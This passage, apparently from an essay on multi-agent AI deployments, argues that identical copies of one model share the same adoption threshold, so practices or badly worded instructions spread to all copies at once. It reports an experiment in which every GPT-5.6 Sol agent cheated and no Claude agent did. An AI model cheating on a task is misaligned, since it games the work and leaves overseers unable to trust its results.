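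Identical agents could also make mistakes spread further. Unlike the people in Granovetter's crowds, copies of one model with the same instructions have much the same threshold. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, every GPT-5.6 Sol agent cheated and no Claude agent did. If a company runs hundreds of copies of one model, all of them may adopt a safety practice or none may, and a badly worded instruction would reach them all as quickly as a good one.
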